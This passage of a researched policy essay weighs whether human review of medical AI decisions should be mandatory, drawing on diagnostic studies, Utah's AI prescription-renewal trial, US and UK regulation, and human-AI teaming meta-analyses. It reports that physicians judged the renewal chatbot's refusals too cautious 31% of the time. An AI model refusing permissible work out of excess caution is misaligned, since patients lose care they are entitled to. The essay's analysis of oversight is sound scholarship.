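| Diagnosing 56 difficult cases by ordering tests | Right about four times as often, at 19.1% lower cost | – | Without colleagues, textbooks or the internet |
| Diagnostic reasoning, median score | 92% | 76% | With the same AI, GPT-4, to help them |
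| Reaching the right insulin dose, median time | 15 days | More than 56 days | Usual care |

The doctors often worked under unusual conditions. In *Towards Conversational Diagnostic AI* (2024), which tested Google's AMIE system, each actor had two typed conversations of up to 20 minutes, one with a primary care doctor and one with AMIE, in random order and without knowing which was which. This was a good blind test, but most doctors are used to seeing and hearing their patients, while a chatbot always works by typing.

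The puzzle cases come from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. *Advancing Medical Artificial Intelligence Using a Century of Cases* (Buckley, Conci and colleagues, 2025) tested OpenAI's o3 model on 377 of them. The doctors' score comes from an older experiment. *Towards Accurate Differential Diagnosis with Large Language Models* (McDuff, Schaekermann and colleagues, 2023) asked 20 internists to diagnose 302 cases. Buckley and colleagues report that the doctors ranked the right diagnosis first in 24% of cases when they could search for information. That is a fairer figure than the 15.9% they scored without searching, since doctors can look things up, but it is still far below o3's score.

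McDuff and colleagues' experiment also bears on the essay's second step. They tested a Google model that is now several generations old, and counted how often the right diagnosis appeared anywhere in a list of ten. It appeared in about 34 to 36% of cases for unaided doctors, 44% for doctors with search tools, 52% for doctors with the AI, and 59% for the AI alone. So the AI helped doctors more than searching did, but they would have scored higher still by copying its list. This matches the essay's pattern, although these doctors were new to the tool and asked only about three questions per case.

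The 56 cases in the third row also come from the *New England Journal*. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025), which presents Microsoft's diagnostic system, notes that the journal selects cases for difficulty and teaching value, so it is not surprising that doctors struggled. The study also did not let them consult colleagues, which a doctor in practice would do first with a baffling patient.

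The insulin trial is the only comparison in the table that followed real patients and measured an outcome that matters to them. In *Use of Voice-Based Conversational Artificial Intelligence for Basal Insulin Prescription Management*, Nayak, Vakili and colleagues (2023) randomly assigned 32 adults with type 2 diabetes to usual care or to a smart speaker that asked about their blood sugar each day and told them how much insulin to take. After eight weeks, 13 of the 16 patients with the speaker had their blood sugar under control, compared with 4 of the 16 in usual care. Neither group had a severe episode of low blood sugar.

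In this small trial, the speaker followed fixed rules from professional guidelines, using a protocol that each patient's clinician had chosen and approved beforehand. The researchers write that they didn't design it to decide doses independently. It seems to have outperformed usual care because it adjusted doses about seven times in eight weeks, compared with fewer than two under usual care. The trial is therefore quite good evidence that patients lose out when every small change has to wait for an appointment, but weak evidence that AI has better judgement than doctors. A clinician could still choose the protocol and leave the daily steps to software.

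Emanuel and his co-authors acknowledge that most of their evidence comes from simulations. They also note that a few studies since 2024 found doctors as good as AI or better, for instance at diagnosing an intermittent irregular heartbeat and in cases with atypical features, and that researchers who try to trip up language models still find them unpredictable. They set aside an analysis of 83 studies that showed no clear advantage for AI, because 80 of those studies used older versions of ChatGPT. That is reasonable, since newer models are much stronger, but their own 92% figure comes from GPT-4, which OpenAI has also long since replaced.

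Two of the authors stand to gain if regulators accept the argument. Neal Khosla is chief executive of Curai Health, which provides primary care online using AI, and Vinod Khosla has invested in both Curai and OpenAI. The Medical Republic's *JAMA editors hallucinating, not AI* adds that Emanuel is a partner at a venture firm with health investments. Vinay Prasad, an oncologist who finds the essay's central claim plausible, replies that most *JAMA* essays come from people who profit from what they recommend. Other researchers carried out the comparisons, so readers can check them, though the AMIE and Microsoft studies come from companies that also develop AI.

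### Where there is no doctor

The argument from access rests on a much weaker premise. If a patient would otherwise see nobody, an AI only has to be better than no care, not better than a good doctor. The physician Robert Wachter has predicted that AI-only care will be medicine's "economy class". The *JAMA* essay rejects that description, but someone who accepts it could still want AI-only care for people who can get nothing else.

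The argument is strongest where specialists are very scarce. Brown and Yamoah cite a study at three Zambian health facilities between 2021 and 2023, in which cloud-based software matched radiologists at reading chest X-rays. If a radiologist had to sign every result, a clinic without one would have to send its images elsewhere and wait, or stop screening. Brown and Yamoah favour a right to request human review, which would burden such a clinic far less.

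Rich countries also have gaps in access to care. Medical Economics (2026) reports that the Association of American Medical Colleges projects a shortage of up to 86,000 physicians in the United States by 2036. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) reports that 22.1% of adults in Utah have no primary care provider. It also cites an estimate linking about 125,000 American deaths a year to patients not taking their medicines as prescribed. Faster prescription renewals could prevent only some of those deaths, because people also skip medicines for reasons such as cost and side effects.

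Without the AI, patients in Utah would usually still get some care. A pharmacist there may already give an emergency refill without the prescriber's approval, for up to 30 days or the quantity last dispensed, and doctors on telehealth platforms renew prescriptions for patients they have never met. The Office cites these facts to defend AI renewals, arguing that ordinary renewals are often hasty too, with a covering clinician giving limited attention to each request in a queue, and that it would be unfair to hold the AI to a standard that people don't meet. But it concedes that a patient's full history matters most in long-term illness, which is the kind of illness the state chose for its trial.

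### Utah's trial of AI prescription renewals

In January 2026 Utah began a trial in which a chatbot made by Doctronic renews prescriptions. American law reserves prescribing for licensed professionals, so the state used a "regulatory sandbox", which lets officials waive laws for promising technology (Perrone, 2026, *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?*). The chatbot can renew about 190 common medicines for chronic conditions, but it can't start a new treatment, change an existing one or handle controlled drugs. It asks about side effects, allergies and other medicines, and refers difficult cases to a physician.

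The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) describes the state's plan to withdraw physician review in stages. In phase one, a physician approves every renewal before it reaches the pharmacy. In phase two, a physician reviews renewals soon after the chatbot has issued them. In phase three, physicians check only a random sample. Healthesystems, a company that manages pharmacy benefits, reports that phase one covers 250 patients and phase two the next 1,000, with every decision reviewed in both. But Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that Doctronic will sample only 10% of cases in phase two.

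This withdrawal had not begun by August 2026. Seven months into the trial, Doctronic's co-chief executive, Matt Pavelle, told Fierce Healthcare that doctors were still in the loop. Utah has tested the AI only with a compulsory human decision, so its results can't yet show what happens without one.

The results from the first five months show how often the reviewers, who were Doctronic's own physicians, agreed with the chatbot. The chatbot recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the first reviewer agreed with 91% of those recommendations. In the rest, the reviewer asked for more information and a second physician looked at the case. At least one physician found the renewal appropriate for 97% of the recommended renewals. Out of every 100 requests, the first reviewer questioned six or seven renewals, and about two remained in doubt after the second review. When the chatbot declined to renew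 and referred a patient on clinical grounds, physicians thought it too cautious 31% of the time.

In most of the disputed renewals, the second physician thought the first had been wrong to ask extra questions. Emanuel might take this as a small example of reviewers adding needless delay, but nobody has reported whether those patients would have been safe without the questions. The American College of Physicians similarly told the state's medical board that agreement rates alone don't establish that the tool is safe to use independently.

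The numbers of patients are also too small to reveal rare harms. If none of the 250 patients in phase one suffered serious harm, the true rate could still be as high as about 1.2%, by the usual rule of dividing three by the number of patients. At that rate, 1,200 of every 100,000 patients would be seriously harmed.

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's early status report, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, says that neither Doctronic nor the public had reported a serious safety incident. Outside testers who tried to misuse the system found vulnerabilities. The Office also says it doesn't yet have robust evidence of benefits because it left most of those measurements for later phases.

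In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) signed a letter calling for the programme's immediate suspension. They complained that the state had gone ahead without consulting them and that patients might stay for months or years on medicines that no longer suited them. The state refused on grounds that are awkward for opponents of physician review, saying that the programme was already operating safely because a licensed physician reviewed every decision.

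The doctors did change the programme. In May the Office proposed removing flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeats, and requiring the chatbot to ask patients on blood thinners about signs of bleeding before each renewal. It also wanted Doctronic to delete a claim in its terms of service that it "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice". By the time the State of Utah presented *Healthcare AI* to the board, officials had removed one drug and started an independent evaluation, and were asking the board to help assess about 40 new proposals for trials.

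The trial weakens one form of the access argument, because patients could use the service at any hour even though a physician approved every renewal. Physician review may become too slow or expensive with many thousands of patients, but Utah hasn't yet published evidence of that.

### Deregulation in the United States

Some people object to mandates in general because they delay useful tools. Emanuel told Southwick that hospitals have tested few systems on real patients partly because the rules on approval, liability and payment don't allow for autonomous AI. Regulators want evidence from real care before they let an AI act alone, but researchers can't fully get that evidence until it is allowed to. Utah's phases are one solution. A hospital can also run a tool silently beside its doctors and compare their decisions, but this doesn't show what would have happened to patients if staff had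 followed the tool.

The federal government has moved partway towards the critics' view. Marty Makary, speaking as head of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, said the agency was "here to promote AI" and would "get out of the way". STAT's *Medical AI safety research must be ramped up now* quotes these remarks and warns that medicine is unprepared for autonomous chatbots. The FDA has also signalled that it doesn't plan to intervene in Utah, according to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026).

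In January 2026 the FDA replaced its 2022 guidance on clinical decision support, or software that advises health professionals. A 2016 law exempts such software from device regulation if it meets certain conditions. One is that the professional can independently review the basis for a recommendation and so need not rely mainly on the software. The FDA had previously held that software should offer a list of options to qualify. Under the new guidance, it doesn't intend to enforce device rules against software that gives a single recommendation, if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. The change doesn't apply to the X-ray tool, because software that analyses medical images still counts as a device.

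In December 2025 the US health department also proposed dropping its "model card" requirements, as part of a package to reduce the burden on developers. Under a 2024 rule, developers of certified health record software must tell users about the predictive tools they supply, including what data went into them, how well they performed in testing and what their known limits are. Developers must keep supplying this information unless a final rule removes the requirement.

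These two measures fit badly with the *JAMA* essay, even though both relax the rules. The FDA exempts advisory software on the understanding that a professional will judge its advice, so the exemption relies on human review. Without model cards, that professional would have less information to judge it by. An opponent of compulsory review could welcome the faster approvals but would have no reason to think that a less informed reviewer makes patients safer.

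The FDA has also begun to consider AI that works without a reviewer. In August 2026 it issued a discussion paper about assessing medical devices that use generative AI similarly to how physicians are evaluated, according to Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026). Utah's officials list a similar idea among their long-term options, a monitored "digital residency" that an AI would complete before it practised. That would require a lot of the developer before approval, but would not require a person to sign off on each decision afterwards.

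### Real patients and unusual ones

The most common reply to the *JAMA* essay is that most of its patients weren't real. Southwick reports that the cardiologist Eric Topol said for this reason that AI's superiority "remains unproven". In the published puzzle cases, someone had already examined the patient, picked out the relevant facts and written them up clearly. Buckley and colleagues warn that careless use of such cases can overstate what AI can do in practice.

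This objection is weakening. Adam Rodman, a physician who worked on the o3 study, told Narang (2026) that the diagnostic performance of language models also holds with real data from an emergency department. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (2026), AMIE talked to real patients at a primary care clinic. Clinicians and patients both gave favourable ratings to most of the 98 conversations they assessed, though the patients were less enthusiastic. But Rodman also said that accurate diagnosis doesn't mean that "just deploying it makes a difference in patient care". Emergency doctors often must decide who needs treatment first and who can go home, sometimes before anyone knows the diagnosis.

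In *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD*, Ranji makes the same objection, based on past efforts to improve hospital care that often raised scores on measurable steps without making patients healthier. His example is a randomised trial in Kenyan primary care clinics, where an AI assistant improved how clinicians documented diagnoses and treatment plans but had no effect on how often treatment failed. This is a good reason to distrust the scores in the table, but it doesn't refute the essay. The Kenyan clinicians kept the final decision, so Emanuel could reply that they may have ignored good advice.

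Another reply is that average accuracy is a poor guide to how a tool will do with an unusual patient. Suppose 2 of the X-ray tool's 200 daily scans show a small shadow near the top of a lung, like the one on the scan of the man with the cough. The tool could miss both, every day, and still be right 95% of the time. A radiologist who was worse on average might be much better at finding those shadows. The essay itself makes an exception for atypical cases, so this worry is more than theoretical.

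*Performance of Clinical AI System and Physicians and Frontier Language Models* (September 2026) is the best recent evidence in the essay's favour on this point. It compared a system called Doctorina, four other AI models and doctors on 150 primary care cases. In the simplest group, Doctorina's first diagnosis was right in 83.5% of cases and the doctors' in 63.9%. In the most complex group, the figures were 80.0% and 36.7%. The researchers read these results as compatible with a similar lead at every level of complexity, so the doctors showed no sign of catching up on harder cases. All five AI systems were wrong in eight cases, and in seven of those every doctor who tried was also wrong, so a human reviewer would probably have corrected very few of those diagnoses. Doctorina itself was wrong in 27 cases, and at least one of the other AI models was right in 19 of them, which suggests that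 a second AI might sometimes make a better reviewer than a doctor. However, the most complex group had only 15 cases, and a complex case isn't necessarily a rare one.

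## The view that oversight should watch the whole system rather than each decision

People who doubt that a radiologist's signature protects patients may still want oversight of the X-ray tool. Those who hold this view want hospitals and regulators to test a system before anyone relies on it, monitor it in use, and restrict or withdraw it when it performs badly. They would keep case-by-case review only where it has been shown to help.

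### Green's objections to human oversight rules

Ben Green, of the University of Michigan, made this case about governments rather than hospitals. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2021), he examined 41 laws, bills, guidance documents and other official papers that call for people to oversee algorithms in the public sector. (Kandikatla and Radeljić date the paper to 2022, when a law journal published it.) Green uses "oversight" to mean a person's judgement at the moment of decision, as when a judge decides whether to follow software that recommends releasing a defendant before trial.

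Twenty of the documents restrict decisions that a machine makes alone, as Article 22 of the GDPR does. Green objects that a token reviewer is enough to satisfy such a rule, and that in courts and child welfare a person usually makes the final decision anyway. Another fourteen emphasise that officials keep their discretion. Canada, for instance, requires a human to make the final decision when a federal agency's use of AI could have a high impact.

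The other seven call for "meaningful" oversight, but none defines it precisely. They suggest a reviewer should be able to disagree with the algorithm, understand how it works, and weigh all the relevant evidence instead of depending on the machine. Green replies that reviewers in most high-stakes settings can already disagree, and tend to disagree in the wrong cases. He thinks the other two conditions are either unlikely to improve decisions or extremely hard to meet.

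Green's evidence includes cases where people trusted software too much and cases where they trusted it too little. London police using live facial recognition judged its matches correct three times as often as they really were. American judges often overrode software that recommended release, which kept more people in jail. They were also often harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same risk score. Green also mentions a counterexample from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where child welfare staff overrode many of the errors made by a tool that scores reports of neglect.

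A radiologist may be better than a judge at checking an AI's output, because she can look for a shadow in the image herself, while a judge can't check whether a defendant will commit another crime. So Green's evidence is a good reason not to assume that review works, but it doesn't establish that review fails in a hospital.

Green's second objection is that these rules make bad systems look acceptable. Wisconsin's Supreme Court acknowledged that COMPAS, software that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again, was imperfect, but let judges consult it in sentencing on the understanding that they would use their discretion. If judges can't tell when the score is wrong, their discretion gives little protection, and the state has adopted a tool that it might otherwise have had to defend on its merits. Vendors and agencies can also blame errors on the person who makes the final decision,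 which is another example of the moral crumple zone. A hospital board could make the same mistake by accepting the X-ray tool's 5% error rate because "a radiologist checks everything", without finding out how many of the errors she catches.

### What Green would do instead

Green proposes "institutional oversight" in two stages. First, an agency must justify in writing why an algorithm is suitable for the decision, and produce evidence that the planned human oversight works. If the algorithm violates fundamental rights, suits the task badly or can't be trusted, the agency shouldn't use it, even with a person in charge. In the second stage, the agency publishes the justification, and may not use the algorithm until the public has had a chance to review it and has approved it through a democratic process.

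Emanuel and Green both think people often override machines badly. Emanuel would therefore remove the reviewer once the AI is good enough, while Green would keep the AI out until the agency has shown that the person and the AI together decide better than the person did before.

To pass Green's first stage, the hospital could test the X-ray tool on 2,000 scans with known answers. The tool would get about 100 wrong. If radiologists working at their normal speed corrected 60 of those and wrongly overturned 20 right reports, 60 errors would remain. That is fewer than the tool would make alone, but the hospital also needs to know how many errors the radiologists would make without it. If they would make 80, the hospital has a case for using the tool. If they would make only 50, the tool has made them worse, and the hospital should not use it even if a radiologist signs each report.

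The second stage is harder to transfer to medicine, since a hospital has no voters. The public might well choose the rule Green distrusts. According to Patient Safety Learning, when a UK commission asked for views on medical AI, patients and the public expected a human clinician to check and validate clinical decisions that involved it. Green could answer that the hospital must still show such checks work. But that evidence may not settle the question for people who want a human involved for reasons other than accuracy.

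Both stages also come before the agency starts using the algorithm, so the X-ray tool could pass them in January and begin to miss shadows in March.

### The UK National Commission

The UK has the most developed official version of system-level oversight. In September 2025 its medicines and devices regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), set up an independent National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare. The commission, chaired by the hospital consultant Alastair Denniston, gathered evidence from more than 12,000 people and published its report on 10 September 2026. The government accepted all 44 recommendations on 6 October, according to the MHRA's *Government Response to the National Commission's Recommendations on the Regulation of AI* (2026), which describes first steps for each. Most of the work of turning them into rules remains.

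The Commission argues that existing regulation suits products that stay the same after approval. AI products may change quickly and perform differently from one hospital to the next, so a single check before sale isn't enough. HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility* sets out the proposals.

One is staged authorisation, which the MHRA's *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026) compares to the L-plates on a learner driver's car. Hospitals would first use a new model under close supervision and tight limits, and the developer would get fuller authorisation only after the model had proved safe in real care. This could help with the shortage of evidence from real patients that Emanuel complained of. Radiologists in the first few hospitals to use the X-ray tool might read every scan, just as doctors review every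 case in the first phase of Utah's prescription trial. Their corrections would protect those patients and show how often the tool is wrong.

Requiring the early hospitals to show that they are ready for AI is sensible, but those hospitals will probably have newer equipment and more staff than average. A tool that does well there could do worse in a small hospital with an old X-ray machine, much as the caesium models failed on the Cumbrian hills.

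The Commission also wants monitoring throughout a product's life. Developers would report on performance more regularly and have a clear way to report any decline. The public could look up a device's safety information, including adverse incidents, and the MHRA could fine developers who broke the law. The Commission would also improve the Yellow Card scheme, through which patients and staff report side effects of medicines and problems with devices. Researchers call this kind of monitoring "algorithmovigilance", a term used in the review *Clinical AI Beyond Development* (El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues, 2026). It is modelled on pharmacovigilance, the practice of watching for a drug's harms after it goes on sale.

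A regulator can only watch the products it knows about. HTN reports that many developers classify their own software as Class I, the lowest-risk group of devices, so the MHRA has a limited understanding of how that software affects patients. The Commission thinks some of these products need more than self-registration.

### Who is responsible under the Commission's plan

The Commission proposes a "shared-responsibility model", with distinct duties for developers, hospitals, professionals and regulators. When a hospital buys an AI product, the contract should state which risk controls each side will provide. This is meant to keep frontline staff from being "left carrying the full weight of post-deployment responsibilities". The health departments would give hospitals a toolbox for judging whether they are ready for a product, and hospitals would share what they learned from using it.

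If the X-ray tool missed more shadows after the hospital bought a new machine, the contract might require the hospital to tell the developer about the purchase and the developer to test the tool on the new machine's images. Without such a clause, each could assume that the other was checking. HSSIB, England's health safety investigator, welcomes the shared model in *Our response to the National Commission recommendations on safe adoption of AI*. It also welcomes a recommendation that the MHRA advise developers on human factors, or how people use equipment under real working conditions.

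Medical Protection, which supports doctors facing negligence claims, welcomed the Commission's warning that clinicians could become a "liability sink" when AI goes wrong. But it was disappointed that the Commission made no specific recommendations on product liability law. This matters in Britain because the law there still derives from the EU's 1985 directive, and the EU's revised directive doesn't apply. A British patient may therefore find it harder than a French one to claim against the developer of faulty software, which would make the doctor easier to sue than the developer.

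The Commission did not give up on human review. Denniston said that people would accept AI in their care only if they knew it was being used, it was safe and humans oversaw it. In workshops held by the Health Foundation, a charity, 78 members of the public treated accuracy as the top priority and human oversight as a critical condition. The two conflict whenever a reviewer adds more errors than she removes, and the workshops' principles don't settle which should then take priority.

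ai@cam's *Reflections on the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare* (2026), from the University of Cambridge's AI programme, comes closer to Green. It warns that a "human in the loop" can become a superficial form of governance, in which a person is nominally responsible for a decision that the system has in practice already settled. But ai@cam doesn't propose to remove the person. It would protect human judgement with requirements for evidence and limits on the actions an AI may take.

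### A scale of autonomy

Hospitals that want to set such limits need a way to describe how much a system may do. Liu and Liu (2026), in *From Decision Support to Delegated Clinical Action*, propose a five-level scale, from A0 to A4. The table applies it to different versions of the chest X-ray tool.

| Level | What the system may do | A version of the X-ray tool |
|---|---|---|
| A0, informational support | Supply information | Shows the patient's earlier scans beside today's |
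| A1, advisory decision support | Advise on a decision | Marks a shadow and suggests a CT scan, while the radiologist writes the report |
| A2, human-confirmed execution | Prepare an action that a person must authorise | Drafts the report and the CT order, and sends them when the radiologist signs |
| A3, bounded delegated action | Act within set limits without approval of each case | Sends "normal" reports on patients under 40 straight to their family doctors |
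| A4, adaptive autonomous management | Manage care over time and adapt what it does | Follows a shadow for a year and decides when to scan again |

Liu and Liu draw attention to two boundaries. One is between A1 and A2, where the system begins to prepare actions that are ready to carry out. At A1 nothing happens unless the radiologist writes something herself, whereas at A2 she can send a finished report with one click. Liu and Liu therefore require her authorisation to be explicit, informed and specific to the case. A radiologist who signs without looking at the scan presumably doesn't meet that standard, even if the hospital's paperwork shows that she authorised the report.

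At A3, unlike A2, the system acts without anyone approving each case beforehand, so system-level oversight has to take over from case-by-case review. Utah's chatbot is at A2 in phase one. It would move to A3 in phase two even if physicians still reviewed every renewal, because they would do so after it had gone out. The smart speaker in the insulin trial was probably already at A3, since clinicians had approved its protocol but not each dose.

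The scale applies to one task and action in a particular workflow, not to a whole product. The X-ray tool could be at A3 for clear scans of young adults and at A1 for suspected tuberculosis. A hospital would record these permissions and their conditions in an "automation scope of practice", a term that echoes the rules on what a nurse or pharmacist may do. It would also need an "autonomy safety case", a document that uses evidence from that deployment to justify the authority given to the system and sets out the remaining risks.

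If the conditions no longer hold, the hospital can withhold an action, move the system down a level or suspend it. Moving down a level means the hospital doesn't have to choose between full use and none. When the X-ray tool began to miss shadows in March, the hospital could have returned it from A3 to A2 if there were still enough radiologists to read the scans.

Liu and Liu present the scale as a proposal and say their examples don't show that delegating any action is safe. They also don't assume that hospitals should move up the scale, since A1 or A2 may remain the right level. Nobody yet knows how much work the documents would take, or whether two hospitals would give the same system the same level. For example, the version of the X-ray tool that drafts a report for signature is at A2 if sending a report counts as an action, but someone who sees a report as mere advice to the family doctor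 could put it at A1.

### Approving software updates in advance

Regulators also have to oversee software that its developer keeps changing. In the United States a developer normally needs the FDA's permission before making a significant change to an authorised device, so a company that could improve its model every few months would have to keep applying or leave hospitals with an outdated version. In December 2022 Congress allowed the FDA to authorise such changes in advance. The developer submits a predetermined change control plan with the device, and if the FDA authorises it, the developer can later make the changes it describes without a new application.

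Under guidance the FDA finalized in December 2024, a plan has three parts. The first describes the specific changes. The second, the modification protocol, sets out how the developer will collect data, retrain the model, test it and release the update, and what results a new version must achieve. The third assesses the benefits and risks of the changes, individually and together.

Suppose the developer of the X-ray tool expects to retrain it on images from new makes of machine. Its plan might require a test on 3,000 scans never used in training, including 300 with small shadows. The new version would have to find at least as many of the shadows as the old one and make no more errors overall. If it failed, the developer couldn't release it under the plan. If the FDA had authorised the tool only as an aid to radiologists, the developer couldn't use the plan to let it clear scans without a radiologist,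 because the changes must stay within the device's intended use.

With such a plan, the FDA judges the test once instead of judging every new version. That is much faster, but the developer runs the test, so patients depend on the developer's honesty and on how closely the 3,000 test scans resemble their own. The MHRA and its Canadian counterpart joined the FDA in publishing principles for these plans in 2023, and the Commission now wants the MHRA to have a clear mechanism for authorising changes in advance. The EU AI Act also doesn't require a new assessment for changes that the developer specified in the first one.

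A change control plan covers only the changes that the developer makes. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* points out that drift can occur without any modification to the model. When the hospital bought its new X-ray machine in March, the software did not change, so nothing in the plan would have triggered a test, and somebody at the hospital had to notice the drift.

### Whether anyone is watching

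The main objection to system-level oversight is that it often doesn't exist. *AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight* (Yesil, 2026) describes an unnamed review of 12 studies of clinical AI deployments. Nearly all the projects involved clinicians in development and testing, but none reported a formal mechanism for continuing clinician oversight after launch.

Yesil concludes that human oversight vanishes when the software goes live. That goes beyond the finding, because a hospital may monitor a system without the researchers mentioning it. With only twelve studies, about a fifth of all deployments could also have a mechanism even if the studies were a random sample and none of their hospitals had one. But researchers who write up a deployment are probably more interested in safety than most, so it is still a bad sign that they don't mention a mechanism.

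*Beyond Model Development in Healthcare AI*, a review of earlier reviews, supports a milder version of the objection. It concludes that the published reviews describe oversight after deployment, but incompletely and with little mature evidence from systems in routine care. Jennifer Dixon, the Health Foundation's chief executive, had a similar worry about Britain. She said the "real test" of the Commission's plans would be whether the NHS had the capacity, skills and systems to monitor AI on the scale now needed.

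A hospital that monitors its systems can still miss a dangerous change, although random checks can catch some. Suppose it stops reviewing every report from the X-ray tool and instead has a radiologist re-read a random 20 of the 200 scans each day. If the tool's error rate rose from 5% to 8%, she would expect to find 32 wrong reports in 20 working days instead of 20, and would probably notice.

Now suppose the new machine affects only small shadows, which appear on 2 scans a day, and the tool goes from missing a quarter of them to missing half. In the same 20 days, her sample would contain about 4 of these scans. The expected number of misses among them would rise from 1 to 2, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. Meanwhile, 10 more patients than before would have gone home with a missed shadow. The hospital could find more of these misses by tracing patients who later had a CT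 scan or a cancer diagnosis, but some of that evidence would take months to arrive.

Case-by-case review also provides some of the information needed for monitoring. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* lists override rates among the things a hospital should track, since a sudden rise in corrections may be the first sign of drift. If nobody reviews individual reports, there are no corrections to count. A hospital that stops reviewing each report therefore needs another source of evidence, such as larger samples or systematic follow-up, and gathering it takes some of the time the hospital hoped to save.

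The man with the cough would have only a one in ten chance of the radiologist re-reading his scan that day. If she reviewed every report and corrected 6 of the day's 10 wrong ones, as before, an error in his report would be much more likely to be corrected. Supporters of system-level oversight have to argue that other patients gain more from the time she saves by not re-reading the other 180 scans, for example because she reads difficult CT scans sooner. That may be true in a hospital with a long queue for CT reports, but it is much less likely in one that uses the tool to employ fewer radiologists.

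## Does a human reviewer make AI-assisted decisions better?

Green would require a hospital to show that human review works before relying on it. Whether review improves accuracy depends on the three rates used earlier: the tool's error rate (*e*), the share of its errors that the reviewer corrects (*c*), and the share of its correct outputs that the reviewer wrongly overturns (*w*).

### When review removes more errors than it adds

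Patients receive the errors the reviewer missed plus the errors she introduced:

final error rate = *e*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*)*w*

The earlier condition for review to reduce errors can be rearranged into a version that is easier to use:

*c* / *w* > (1 − *e*) / *e*

The right-hand side is the number of correct outputs for each wrong one. The X-ray tool produces 19 correct reports for each wrong one, so the radiologist has to be more than 19 times as likely to overturn a wrong report as a correct one.

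The radiologist in the earlier examples managed this when she overturned only 2 right reports a day. Suppose a colleague corrects 40% of the wrong reports and overturns 3% of the right ones. Of the day's 10 wrong reports, he corrects 4 and leaves 6. He also overturns an average of 5.7 of the 190 right ones, so patients get 11.7 wrong reports instead of 10. If the tool were wrong on 20% of scans, he would leave 24 of its 40 errors and overturn 4.8 of its 160 right reports, reducing the number of wrong reports from 40 to 28.8.

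| Tool's error rate | Wrong reports a day without review | Wrong reports a day with his review | Right reports for each wrong one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 40 | 28.8 | 4 |
| 10% | 20 | 17.4 | 9 |
| 5% | 10 | 11.7 | 19 |
| 1% | 2 | 7.1 | 99 |

The reviewer is about 13 times as likely to overturn a wrong report as a right one, so the review reduces errors if the tool is wrong on more than about 7% of scans. On accuracy alone, a hospital could be right to require the review this year but not after a software update that brings the tool's error rate below that level.

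However, *c* and *w* aren't fixed traits of a radiologist, so they have to be measured in experiments. If he comes to trust a better tool, he may check less carefully for its errors. His corrections also depend on whether he and the tool make different mistakes. If both miss shadows that lie behind a rib, *c* is close to zero for those scans, however careful he is.

### Better than the doctor, or better than the machine

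People who report that AI-assisted doctors do better are usually comparing them with doctors who work without AI. A hospital can use that comparison to decide whether to buy the tool. To decide whether a doctor should have to review the tool's output, it needs to compare doctors using the AI with the AI alone.

*Toward trustworthy healthcare AI* argues that studies should test whether physicians with AI outperform physicians alone, partly because regulators require human oversight anyway. It also argues that contests between AI and doctors encourage the misleading idea that AI should replace doctors. This is sensible advice for a hospital that has to keep a doctor involved, but it doesn't help a legislator decide whether to require one, because it assumes the requirement is already in place.

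*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), the largest pooled analysis that the *JAMA* essay relied on, made both comparisons. It covered 106 experiments from 2020 to mid-2023, each of which measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. It reported the results as Hedges' *g*, the difference between two average scores divided by how widely the scores vary. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium. People with AI outperformed people alone by 0.64, but fell short of whichever did better alone, the person or the AI, by 0.23.

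That average combines two opposite results. When people were better than the AI, the combination outperformed both by 0.46, but when the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone by 0.54. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input, so these results are fairly direct evidence about final-decision rules, though most of the decisions weren't medical.

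Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate the pattern with experiments by Cabrera and others, in which the AI was right 73% of the time at each of two tasks. At spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time and people with the AI 69%, which was worse than the AI alone. At identifying birds, people alone were right 81% of the time and people with the AI 90%. The suggested explanation is that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust themselves. The hotel result is striking because the AI was wrong so often. It gave fewer than three right answers for each wrong one, so participants would have improved on it by being about three times as likely to reject a wrong answer as a right one, but they fell short of that.

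These experiments are now old, and few of them involved generative AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (October 2026) published a successor in *AutoAnalysis* that covers only generative AI and includes almost none of the same studies. AI agents searched for the papers, read them and extracted the numbers. Across 420 papers, people with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53, but fell short of whichever did better alone, the people or the AI, by 0.35.

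The second figure is much less certain than the first. It comes from 171 of the 1,955 comparisons, because most of the experiments never tested the AI by itself, and the ones that did may not be typical. The researchers also checked only 30 papers at each stage of the agents' work, although a second AI from another company's model family checked more. The results suggest that better AI has not eliminated the shortfall. It looks larger than the 0.23 of 2024, but the margins of error overlap, so the increase is not good evidence that people become a greater hindrance as AI improves.

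Both analyses are open to a good objection. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) re-analysed the 74 papers behind the first one and found that most had overlooked features of an experiment that help people learn. Someone who sees fifty AI suggestions and never finds out which were wrong has little chance of working out when to distrust the next. So people might be much better reviewers than these experiments suggest. But a radiologist who signs 200 reports a day may never hear what happened to most of those patients either. The objection is therefore strong against the claim that review can't work, but weaker against the claim that it won't work in a hospital that gives its reviewers no feedback.

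### The pooled evidence from medicine

The closest equivalent for medicine is a 2025 review of 52 clinical studies. According to Medical Economics, the review found that physicians working with AI did no better than the AI alone, and no better than whichever of the two performed better alone. *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment* describes a review of 52 studies, evidently the same one, more favorably. It reports that AI generally helped clinicians, but that clinicians working with AI outperformed both the clinician alone and the AI alone less often than expected.

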